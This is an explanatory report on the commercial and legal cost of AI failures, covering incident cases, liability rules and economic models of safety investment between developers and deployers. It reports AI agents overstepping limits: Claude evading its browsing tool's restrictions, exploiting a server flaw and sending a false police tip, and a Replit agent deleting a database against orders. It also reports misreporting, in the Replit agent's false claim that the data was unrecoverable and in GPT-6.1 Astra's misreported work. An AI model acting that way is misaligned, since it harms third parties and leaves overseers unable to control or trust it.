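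A buyer won the Character.ai platform at auction in early December 2026 for "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The two bids total about $52 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, so shareholders are unlikely to receive much. The court still has to approve both sales. The platform is to keep running under its new owner, without the accounts of users under 18.

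### Klarna

The case of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was milder because nobody was hurt and no official intervened. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer service conversations in its first month. The assistant handled two thirds of the company's service chats and, Klarna estimated, did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

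In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

At 2.3 million conversations a month, the promised saving of $40 million a year was only about $1.45 per conversation. Assuming a lost customer costs Klarna $100 in future profit (an invented figure), the saving would disappear if one conversation in 69 drove away a customer whom a human agent would have kept. Klarna could see the lower wage bill at once, but unhappy customers leave over months and rarely explain why.

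Klarna kept using the assistant and by late 2025 credited it with the work of 853 agents and total savings of $60 million. The company added people for the conversations the AI handled badly, while the AI kept doing most of the work. Klarna hasn't published figures for lost customers or the cost of the new staff. OpenAI kept Klarna as a customer, though Klarna's usage may have grown less than it otherwise would have.

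### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In some cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

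*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes incidents in which an agent did little direct harm. It tried to fill in US visa applications but left fields blank, so officials never processed them. It also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which they marked as spam. The authorities were more annoyed that Anthropic told them only months later, apparently after finding the incidents in old logs. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair any damage.

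Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has not said what it loses by doing this, but the evaluations may be less informative as well as slower. An agent that will use the internet for customers is harder to judge in a test without it, and such a test might miss the behaviour that led to the suspension.

Nobody appears to have measured an effect on customers. The best available clue is that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the summer quarter, even though on 30 July and 9 September it disclosed cybersecurity incidents that it considers significantly more severe. Growth did slow, but competition from stronger models probably explains more of the slowdown than distrust does. Figures for the months after the October report are not out yet. Investors were not put off, and in November they bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the planned range.

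Some customers evidently wanted reassurance. In early September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes it as automated monitoring for misuse combined with a promise not to retain the customer's data. A business might otherwise have had to choose between privacy and monitoring.

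Policing customers could cost Anthropic more than the incidents have. Customers it had flagged for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, and the company warned that stricter enforcement might slow its growth. At the third quarter's rate of sales, that share would be roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter. Some of those customers may have broken only commercial terms and posed no danger, and Anthropic would not lose all of them. But that much revenue gives a profit-seeking company a reason to be slow to enforce its rules.

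### Failures that cost little

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database, which at first looked like a commercial disaster. Jason Lemkin, an investor with a large online following, was trying out the product in public and had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent erased records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, then wrongly told him that he could not restore them.

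Lemkin got his data back and went on building software with Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, offered a refund and quickly separated customers' test databases from their live ones. Two months later the company raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion and reported annualised revenue of $150 million, up from $2.8 million less than a year before. Replit might have grown even faster without the incident, but its sales show no sign of harm.

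Replit's customers had good reasons to stay. The product let people who could not program build working software in an afternoon, and rival agents made similar mistakes, so switching would not have gotten them a better product.

Customers may also stay because leaving is expensive. CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. In the following months it still reported keeping 97% of its revenue from existing subscriptions. The update was ordinary software, but businesses that build their work around one developer's AI agents may also put up with serious failures if switching to another supplier would take a year.

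### What share prices show

Researchers usually estimate the cost of failures from share prices. An event study uses the normal relationship between a company's shares and the rest of the market to estimate how the shares would have moved without news of the failure. It treats the difference between the actual and estimated returns, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. If the market rises 1% and a share that normally moves with it falls 2%, the abnormal return is −3%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

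*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% at five US companies after AI incidents. The rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. A loss as large as the five companies' average would worry any board, but five companies are too few to support a general rule. If one of them had lost half its value for an unrelated reason, that alone would have lowered the average by ten percentage points.

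Research on cyberattacks, a much larger field, gives reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and corrected for two common statistical mistakes. Share prices swing more than usual around any big news, so a test based on calm days can show an effect where there is only noise. The share prices of companies hit at the same time also tend to move together, so they are not independent evidence. After these corrections, the study found no statistically significant loss across the market, though individual companies may still have suffered badly.

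Investors also react to things other than harm. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors took it as a sign that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development after a series of hacking incidents. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that global markets dipped the following Monday because investors wondered what a slowdown would do to the economy, so the proposed pause seems to have worried them more than the hacking did.

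Most of the relevant companies had no share price to study. Replit and Character.AI were private, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, a month after its disclosure.

### Which failures companies pay for

| Company | Who suffered | Who could make the company pay | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | A pedestrian | State regulator | Lost its permits; owner closed the programme |
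| Waymo | Nobody, though police had to intervene | State regulator | Lost freeway rides, kept city service |
| Character.AI | Young users and their families | Courts, state officials, investors | Bankruptcy, mainly because of running costs |
| Klarna | Its own customers | Its own customers | Hired people again, kept the AI |
| Anthropic | Public agencies, slightly | White House | Limits on testing, no measured loss of customers |
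| Replit | One customer, who recovered the data | That customer | An apology, a refund and repairs |

The penalty a company faces depends less on how much harm its system caused than on whether somebody has the power to stop sales. Waymo hurt nobody on the freeway and lost part of its service, while CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals and kept nearly all its customers. A driverless taxi needs a permit, so one regulator can quickly shut it out of its whole market. An AI model for office work mostly doesn't need one, so a penalty has to come from thousands of customers separately deciding to leave while they still have work to get done.

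Those customers respond to failures that affect them, that they can recognise, and that a rival would be less likely to make. Klarna's failures met the first two conditions, and that was enough for the company to bring back some human agents. For a company that uses Claude to write code, the false police tip met none of them. Such a company might reasonably worry that an agent that gets around a paywall during a test would also get around a spending cap at work. But the company would have to make that connection itself, and then find a developer whose agents do better.

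Whether a company survives a penalty depends on its finances. Anthropic could pay for repairs out of a cash reserve many times larger than anything Character.AI ever raised. This weakens the hope that the market will weed out careless companies, because it is just as likely to weed out poor ones.

We cannot tell how common any of this is from six companies that were all in the news. Failures that companies kept quiet are missing, and they may have cost the least. Suppose, with invented figures, that admitting a failure costs a company $10 million in lost business, while hiding it costs nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case the company loses $500 million. Admitting the failure then costs less on average if the chance of discovery is above 2%. Cruise's crash happened on a public street, where cameras and witnesses made discovery very likely. A developer whose agent misbehaves during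 a private test may be the only one with the logs. If it expects to lose customers by admitting the failure, it also has a reason not to examine those logs closely.

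## How model providers and the businesses that use them share the cost of safety

Many deployers build a developer's model into a product for their own customers, such as a customer-service assistant. In January 2026, for example, the software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its platforms. The terms are private, but according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026), the deal's value depends on how many of ServiceNow's customers use the models. Those customers may come to rely on OpenAI through their contracts with ServiceNow.

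When a model makes a mistake, the customer usually complains to the business that deployed it. That business may have to pay for an error it did not make and could not have fixed on its own.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay.

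In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

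No supplier of the chatbot took part in the case, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It was probably fairly simple, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot built on a frontier model. Whether an airline could recover its money from the model's developer would depend on its contract.

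### What developers' contracts cover

The standard contracts leave the deployer with most of the cost of errors. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which OpenAI has since revised. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's legal costs and damages if an outsider sues it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
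| Accuracy of outputs | No warranty | No guarantee, though the service should match its documentation |
| Who must judge whether an output is fit to use | Customer | Customer |
| Lawsuits claiming that an output infringes intellectual property | Anthropic indemnifies the customer, with exceptions | OpenAI indemnifies the customer, with exceptions |
| Lawsuits over the customer's own application | No indemnity for the customer | Customer indemnifies OpenAI |
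| Limit on other claims | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

The limit is low compared with what errors can cost. Suppose a business gives an agent 10,000 of the hypothetical $200 tasks in a year, at $5 each in fees. The agent gets 5% of them wrong, and a checker catches 90% of those 500 errors, so 50 get through. At $5,000 each, they cost the business $250,000. The business could claim at most the $50,000 it paid in fees, and it would probably get nothing, because the developer never promised that the answers would be right.

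Developers may accept the risk of copyright claims because they chose the training data and customers can't inspect it. The cost of a wrong answer depends more on how the deployer uses the model. A mistake about refunds does no harm in a draft that somebody corrects, but it can cost hundreds of dollars on an airline's website.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give customers a reason to keep safeguards switched on. OpenAI's indemnity for infringing outputs does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant filters or safety features. But the indemnity covers only intellectual property, so a deployer that gives a customer dangerous advice would have no indemnity whether or not it had switched off a safeguard.

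Anthropic requires its customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. It is unclear how much this warning would protect those customers. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one part of the website against another.

OpenAI's terms for Dots, its personal agents, make users responsible for whatever the agents do, share or buy on their behalf, and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. A user who receives the wrong goods has to take the error up with the bank or payment provider. Users who hoped to save time therefore have to check the agents' work themselves.

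Large customers can negotiate better terms. Both developers send most disputes to private arbitration, so there may never be many public rulings on how much they pay.

### How much safety a deployer buys

Even with contracts like these, a developer can charge more for a safer model, and Tsoy works out how much safety this produces. One example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies make their decisions in this order:

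1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each deployer negotiates an access fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to do for its own product.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Each party anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves them from last to first. A deployer's cost per unit sold is a + b/n^β, where a is the unit's cost with a perfectly trained model and b/n^β is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The symbols are defined below and are unrelated to the same letters in the formulas above. The figures are invented.

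| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of safety-training examples behind the product, weighted by how well they fit its task | varies |
| β | How quickly accidents become rarer as examples are added | 1 |
| b | Accident penalty: the cost of preventable accidents per unit sold when n is 1 | bA is $10 million |
| A | Profit a deployer loses when its cost per unit rises by $1 | bA is $10 million |
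| λ | What one more example costs the deployer | $10 |

Accidents reduce a deployer's profit by bA/n^β. Another example is worth paying for as long as it prevents more than λ of that loss. The saving from one more example is βbA/n^(1+β), and setting it equal to λ gives the deployer's target for n:

**k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))**

In the example, k_m is the square root of 10,000,000/10, or 1,000 examples. At that point accidents cost the deployer $10,000, which is also what it would spend on the examples if it paid for all of them.

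If the accident penalty b doubles, perhaps because fines go up, the target rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%, to 1,414 examples. Preventable accidents fall by only 29%, because each extra example prevents fewer accidents than the one before. A regulator that wanted to halve them would have to quadruple the penalty, or multiply it by eight if accidents fell more slowly with training, at β = 0.5.

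The penalty b includes only costs the deployer bears, such as fines and a damaged reputation. Moffatt spent 15 months getting C$812 from Air Canada. If only one misled passenger in 50 were that persistent, the airline would pay an average of about C$16 per error and would have much less reason to fix its chatbot.

### Why the developer may do too little

The developer's training examples are less useful to a deployer than the deployer's own, because they don't come from the deployer's line of work. Tsoy represents this by raising the developer's number of examples to the power ρ, the transferability, which lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the developer's 160,000 examples are worth 400 of the deployer's own, so a deployer with a target of 1,000 adds 600 itself. If the developer provided more, the deployer would reduce its own contribution to keep the total at 1,000.

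The developer's extra training saves deployers money, and the developer recovers a fraction φ of that saving through the access fee, where φ is its bargaining power. Suppose φ is 0.5, the developer has 16 deployers, and it can produce examples for 10 cents each. Each deployer pays the fee as a subscription, regardless of how much it uses the model.

| | What the developer chooses | What would maximise the industry's profit |
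|---|---|---|
| Developer's examples | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| Their worth in a deployer's own examples | 400 | 800 |
| Examples each deployer adds | 600 | 200 |
| Developer's spending | $16,000 | $64,000 |
| Spending by all 16 deployers | $96,000 | $32,000 |
| Total spending | $112,000 | $96,000 |

If deployers keep the same target, the developer trains its model on a quarter as many examples as would be best for the developer and deployers together. The general fraction is φ^(1/(1−ρ)), here 0.5², as long as deployers add some training of their own in both cases.

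The extra 480,000 examples would cost the developer $48,000 and save the deployers $64,000. Fees would rise by only half the saving, $32,000, so the developer would lose $16,000. Everyone would be better off if each deployer paid the developer a further $1,000 to $2,000. But each deployer negotiates separately, after the developer has finished its training, and would rather let the others pay.

In this example the developer's reluctance wastes money without making the products less safe, because the deployers make up the difference. That changes when a developer has many deployers, because it trains its model once and collects a fee from each of them, so every additional deployer makes safety training more profitable. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer with more than 40 deployers would do all the training itself, and the safety of the deployers' products would then depend on how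 much of the gain the developer could capture. Frontier developers have far more than 40 business customers, so this may be the more realistic case for errors that are common to many kinds of work.

In Tsoy's model, moving the cost of accidents from deployers to the developer would not change the amount of safety training. The developer would raise its fees to cover the risk. This result depends on the developer and each deployer negotiating over safety training as well as the fee. ServiceNow may be able to do that, but a small business that clicks "I agree" cannot. A law that created new penalties, instead of dividing up existing ones, could increase safety training, at least where training can prevent most of the accidents.

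### What competition between deployers does

Deployers invest more in safety when they compete than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's total profit. When a travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers increase the agency's profit but add little to the industry's, because they mostly come from other agencies.

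The size of the effect depends on how similar the deployers' products are, which Tsoy measures with γ. It is close to 0 for unrelated products and close to 1 for nearly identical ones. In Tsoy's formulas, with 16 deployers and γ = 0.5, a deployer puts six times as much weight on its own costs as the industry as a whole does. If β is also 1, the deployer's safety target is about 2.4 times the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

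This doesn't mean that deployers make their products too safe, because the industry's profit doesn't include customers' gains or losses. When Tsoy adds the value customers get from the products, the deployers' target is only about 7% too high in the same example, and that calculation still omits harm to customers from accidents. Including this harm would usually justify more training, except when training can't prevent most of it, because cheaper products then sell more and cause more accidents.

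With more competitors, each deployer also sells less and gains less from reducing its costs. In Tsoy's formulas, going from two deployers to 16 lowers each one's safety target by about 44%. A deployer in a crowded market therefore invests more than deployers would collectively prefer, but less than it would with a single rival.

Charging by the token makes the developer's shortfall worse. A subscription fee of $1 costs the deployer exactly $1. A token fee raises the cost of every unit the deployer sells and also loses it customers. In the same example, each $1 the developer collects this way reduces the deployer's profit by $1.26. The developer can therefore collect less before the deployer refuses, and it trains on about 16% of the best number of examples instead of 25%. This matters because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based fees.

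### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy assumes that deployers have similar costs, though real ones include both airlines with large legal departments and two-person start-ups. Tsoy also assumes that no deployer gains enough from AI to drive the others out of the market, and that there is only one developer. Tsoy argues that adding rival developers would lower fees without changing the amount of safety training, as long as deployers find it costly to switch between them.

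The model's most important limit is that it covers only everyday errors, which become steadily rarer with more training, and not catastrophes. A deployer that has never seen a catastrophic failure can't tell from its accident costs whether another thousand training examples would make one less likely.

The model also assumes that safety training never makes a product less useful. Developers can come close to this by mixing in ordinary training data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, but some AI systems still refuse harmless requests after safety training.

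### When weak regulation lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level set by regulators never lowers the total amount of safety training, though a very strict rule might drive companies out of the market. If deployers already aim for 1,000 safety training examples per finished product, a minimum of 900 changes nothing, but a minimum of 1,200 makes each of the 16 deployers add 800 examples instead of 600. The developer does as much as before.

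*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a different model, in which a weak rule can do harm. A developer first builds an AI model with some level of safety and performance, and a deployer then improves both. They split the revenue, which grows with the product's safety and performance. Each pays for its own improvements, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

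In the simplest example, the developer and the deployer split the revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires finished products to reach 0.4 but sets no rule for the developer. The rule lowers safety even though the product already meets it, because the developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.4 whatever happens. The developer stops investing in safety, and the deployer provides only the required 0.4.

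| Rule | Developer's contribution | Deployer's contribution | Product's safety | Developer's profit from safety | Deployer's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.3, product 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

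The developer gives up 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. Below 0.375 the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping, and at 0.5 or above the product is at least as safe as it was without the rule.

Rules can still backfire when the companies negotiate how to split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 versions of the game and found rules that backfired under all three bargaining methods they tried. They also proved that every game with this kind of cost has some weak rule that backfires, provided both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation.

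Stricter rules for both companies can make both richer, as the last two rows show. Without a rule, each company invests too little because it pays the whole cost of its work but receives only half the revenue. They could agree to do more, but the deployer moves last and would profit by breaking the agreement. The developer knows this, so it would not keep its side either unless a legal minimum made the agreement binding.

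### Why the two models disagree

The two analyses differ mainly in how the deployer reacts when the developer does less. In Tsoy's, the deployer has a target for the finished product and makes up any shortfall, with or without regulation, so a minimum below that target gives the developer no new opportunity to shift work to the deployer. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer always adds 0.25, however safe the developer has made the model. If the developer cuts its contribution by 0.1, the product gets worse by 0.1 and the developer loses revenue. A minimum for the finished product forces the deployer to make up the shortfall, so the developer can shift some of its work to the deployer.

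When the developer's pay is set also affects its incentive to leave safety work to deployers. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer negotiates its fee after training the model, so deployers pay less if it leaves them more work. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the developer's share of revenue is fixed before anyone invests, so it receives the same amount for a product with a given level of safety, whoever did the work.

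Neither paper tests its model on real companies. Tsoy's description of the deployer seems reasonable for errors like Air Canada's, because an airline knows its refund policy and can test and correct its chatbot's answers until they are good enough. The description is less convincing for faults like those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If an agent misreports its work, a deployer can limit the damage by checking that work or restricting the agent's access, but it has little chance of training the tendency out of a model it doesn't control.

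A regulator unsure which economic model is more accurate could set a minimum safety level for the developer. In Tsoy's model this never lowers total safety, and Laufer and colleagues found that a rule aimed only at the developer never backfires. Colorado's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 1047 and the EU AI Act all include attempts to define which duties belong to developers and which to the businesses that build on their models. These definitions can change how much work each company does, even when the product already meets the required standard.

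## How liability turns harm to others into a cost for the developer

A business that stops checking its AI agent usually counts only its own losses, and a developer that skips a safeguard can do the same. Liability law can make the developer pay for other people's losses by letting victims sue. In the developer's profit equation, liability raises a and b, the shares of everyday and catastrophic harm that the developer pays for. How far it raises them depends on the legal rule, what victims can prove, and how much the developer owns.

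### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an American case of 1947, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

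**B < P × L**

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists usually treat P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a $10 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 3% to 2%. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, twice its cost, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If another $10 million safeguard would cut the chance by only a further 0.4 percentage points, it would prevent $8 million of expected harm, and the developer can leave it out without being negligent.

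A developer that cares only about profit will buy the worthwhile safeguard to avoid owing $2 billion in 3% of cases, or $60 million on average. Once it has the safeguard, it owes nothing even if the disaster happens anyway, so the victims bear the remaining risk, which costs them $40 million on average.

A court can find out what it costs to keep an attendant on a barge, but it would have much more trouble estimating how far another month of testing would have reduced the chance that an agent breaks into a hospital's network. The developer may not know either. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define how careful AI companies have to be. Courts often look at what other companies do, though Hand ruled in an earlier case that a whole industry can be careless.

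### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions must compensate anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions they took.

The developer in the example would buy the same safeguard under either rule, because the safeguard costs $10 million and saves $20 million. But under strict liability the developer also pays for the risk that remains. Suppose selling the agent earns $45 million before these costs.

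| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before safety and liability | $45 million | $45 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected payments to victims | $0 | $40 million |
| Profit or loss | $35 million profit | $5 million loss |

Under strict liability, the developer would withdraw the agent, limit it to safer jobs, or raise the price until fewer people used it. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that negligence rules affect how carefully a company does something, while strict liability also affects how much of it the company does. Much of the risk from AI may depend on how many agents are running and what they can access, and a court is unlikely to find a developer negligent just for selling more of them.

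American product liability falls between the two rules. Courts call it strict, but a victim who blames a product's design has to show that the design was defective. Many courts decide this by weighing the danger against the cost of a safer design, which is close to Hand's comparison.

### Harm larger than the company

Both rules assume the company can pay. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, gives the example of a company worth $800 billion that causes $5 trillion in damage. Even if the victims took everything the company owned, they would get 16 cents for each dollar they lost. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

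It also weakens the incentive to prevent the disaster. In the case of the hypothetical developer worth $100 billion, a safeguard that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save society $5 billion on average but save the company at most $0.8 billion. The company would probably save less than that, because it would lose much of its value after such a disaster before anyone could collect.

The company has the full incentive to prevent harm well below $800 billion. But a start-up that owns $5 million would lose no more from a $1 billion accident than from a $5 million one, so the threat of lawsuits has the least effect on companies with the least to lose. A large developer might even leave the riskiest work to a small partner.

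### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a remedy for the judgment-proof problem. He argued that courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. A company can afford damages for a near miss but not for a catastrophe, so this would make it pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

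Suppose Ball's company causes ten near misses a year on average, each doing $20 million of harm, and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $5 billion a year, and the company could pay at most $0.8 billion of that. Spreading the remaining $4.2 billion over the near misses adds $420 million to each award. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save the company $2.6 billion a year, which equals the harm it prevents. With ordinary damages, the safeguard would save the company only $0.5 billion a year.

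The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 0.01%, the punitive damages in the example would be ten times too high, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. A catastrophe might also come without any near misses, and then the company would have paid nothing in advance.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement, and a legislature could do so, but the Constitution would still limit the awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is 21 to 1. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. Punishing a company for harm that has not happened to anyone would probably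 face a similar challenge.

Companies might also reduce near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If the company in the example halved its near misses by training its agents to stay away from victims who sue, it would save $2.2 billion a year but prevent only $100 million of harm. Weil proposes that courts award the largest damages in cases where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. That would work if courts could recognise those cases, but companies would still have a strong reason to hide near misses, since each one that came to light would cost them $440 million.

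### What victims have to prove

A victim who sues for negligence normally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The $10 million safeguard cut the chance of disaster from 3% to 2%, so it would have prevented only one disaster in three. Unless the victims had better evidence about their particular accident, they would lose, and the developer could skip a worthwhile safeguard without owing damages. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the developer's system caused the harm.

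Even identifying the developer can be difficult. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) recounts reports that OpenAI did not realise its agent had broken into Hugging Face until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A smaller victim might never have found out whose agent it was. If only one victim in four could identify the developer, the $10 million safeguard would save the developer $5 million instead of $20 million, so it would no longer be worth buying.

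In November 2025, as Porcaro notes, Anthropic revealed that state-backed hackers had tried to break into US government systems with Claude's help. The victims of such an attack cannot realistically sue the hackers. They may also struggle to sue the developer, because courts often treat a criminal's deliberate act as the cause of the harm and excuse the maker of the tool, unless the maker should have foreseen the crime. AI developers have warned about misuse so often that it is harder for them to claim they could not have foreseen it. The Institute for Law & AI nevertheless told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter misuse. If developers had to pay for all misuse, they would watch for it more closely, but they might also turn away honest security testers whose work mostly benefits other people.

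An agent can also break into a system when nobody wanted it to. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software acting on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Weil fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law would hold nobody responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more hopeful about civil cases. He told a Senate hearing that state tort law, the general law on compensation for injuries, and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices are both flexible enough to apply to AI.

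Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make all of these problems worse. Their developers cannot monitor how people use the models or withdraw them after an accident, and users can train away the safeguards. The person who caused the harm may be anonymous or have no money to compensate victims. But if victims could always sue the developer instead, the developer might owe compensation for the acts of thousands of strangers, most of whom never paid it anything. Kahn notes that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which mostly sells competing closed models, warned that powerful open models would bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems".

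### Should the developer or the operator pay?

The developer trains a model, but the business that uses it decides what to do with it and whether to check its work. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), compares what happens when the developer has to pay for harm with what happens when the business (the "operator") does.

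Suppose an architect is deciding whether to build a risky design that would earn them $40,000. There is a 30% chance that the design is dangerous, in which case building it would do $200,000 of harm to other people and $40,000 of damage to the architect's reputation. An AI system recommends for or against building. The paper defines the system's accuracy as the probability that it has sound information, in which case its recommendation is right. Otherwise, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The architect can spend $2,000 on a check that exposes unsound information 80% of the time. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but customers cannot see whether it has done so.

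These numbers come from the paper's example, with each unit taken as $10,000. The paper's formulas give the following results, where the combined profit is what the architect and developer earn together after compensating victims.

| Accuracy before the developer invests | Who pays for harm | Architect checks? | Final accuracy | Chance of harm | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Operator | Yes | 50% | 1.5% | $11,200 |
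| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 5.5% | $9,900 |
| 80% | Operator | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | $20,400 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | $21,900 |
| 90% | Operator | No | 90% | 1.5% | $23,600 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 0.3% | $26,000 |

When the architect is liable, the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable instead, it improves the system, but the architect stops checking. Architect liability gives the higher combined profit only while the checking is worth more than the developer's improvements. In this example, that is when the system's starting accuracy is below about 65%. Above that, developer liability gives the higher profit, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

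At 80%, developer liability leads to more accidents but is more profitable, because checking costs money and makes the architect abandon some safe designs. A regulator who doubted that money could make up for a death might still prefer to make the architect liable.

If customers could see how accurate the system was, making the operator liable would give both the operator and the developer the right incentives, because the developer could charge for improvements. De Chiara and colleagues also consider splitting liability between the operator and the developer, which gives each part of the incentive it needs. A third option makes the developer liable only if the operator checked the output. Operators would then check more, sometimes just to shift liability to the developer, and courts would need proof of the check.

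These results differ from Tsoy's finding that it makes no difference who pays for accidents. In Tsoy's model, the developer and deployer negotiate over safety training, which requires the deployer to know how much training there was. The Barcelona paper assumes the deployer can't tell. That seems closer to the position of a small business, though even a small business can now look up test results. The paper also assumes that whoever is liable can pay, so its results don't apply to catastrophes.

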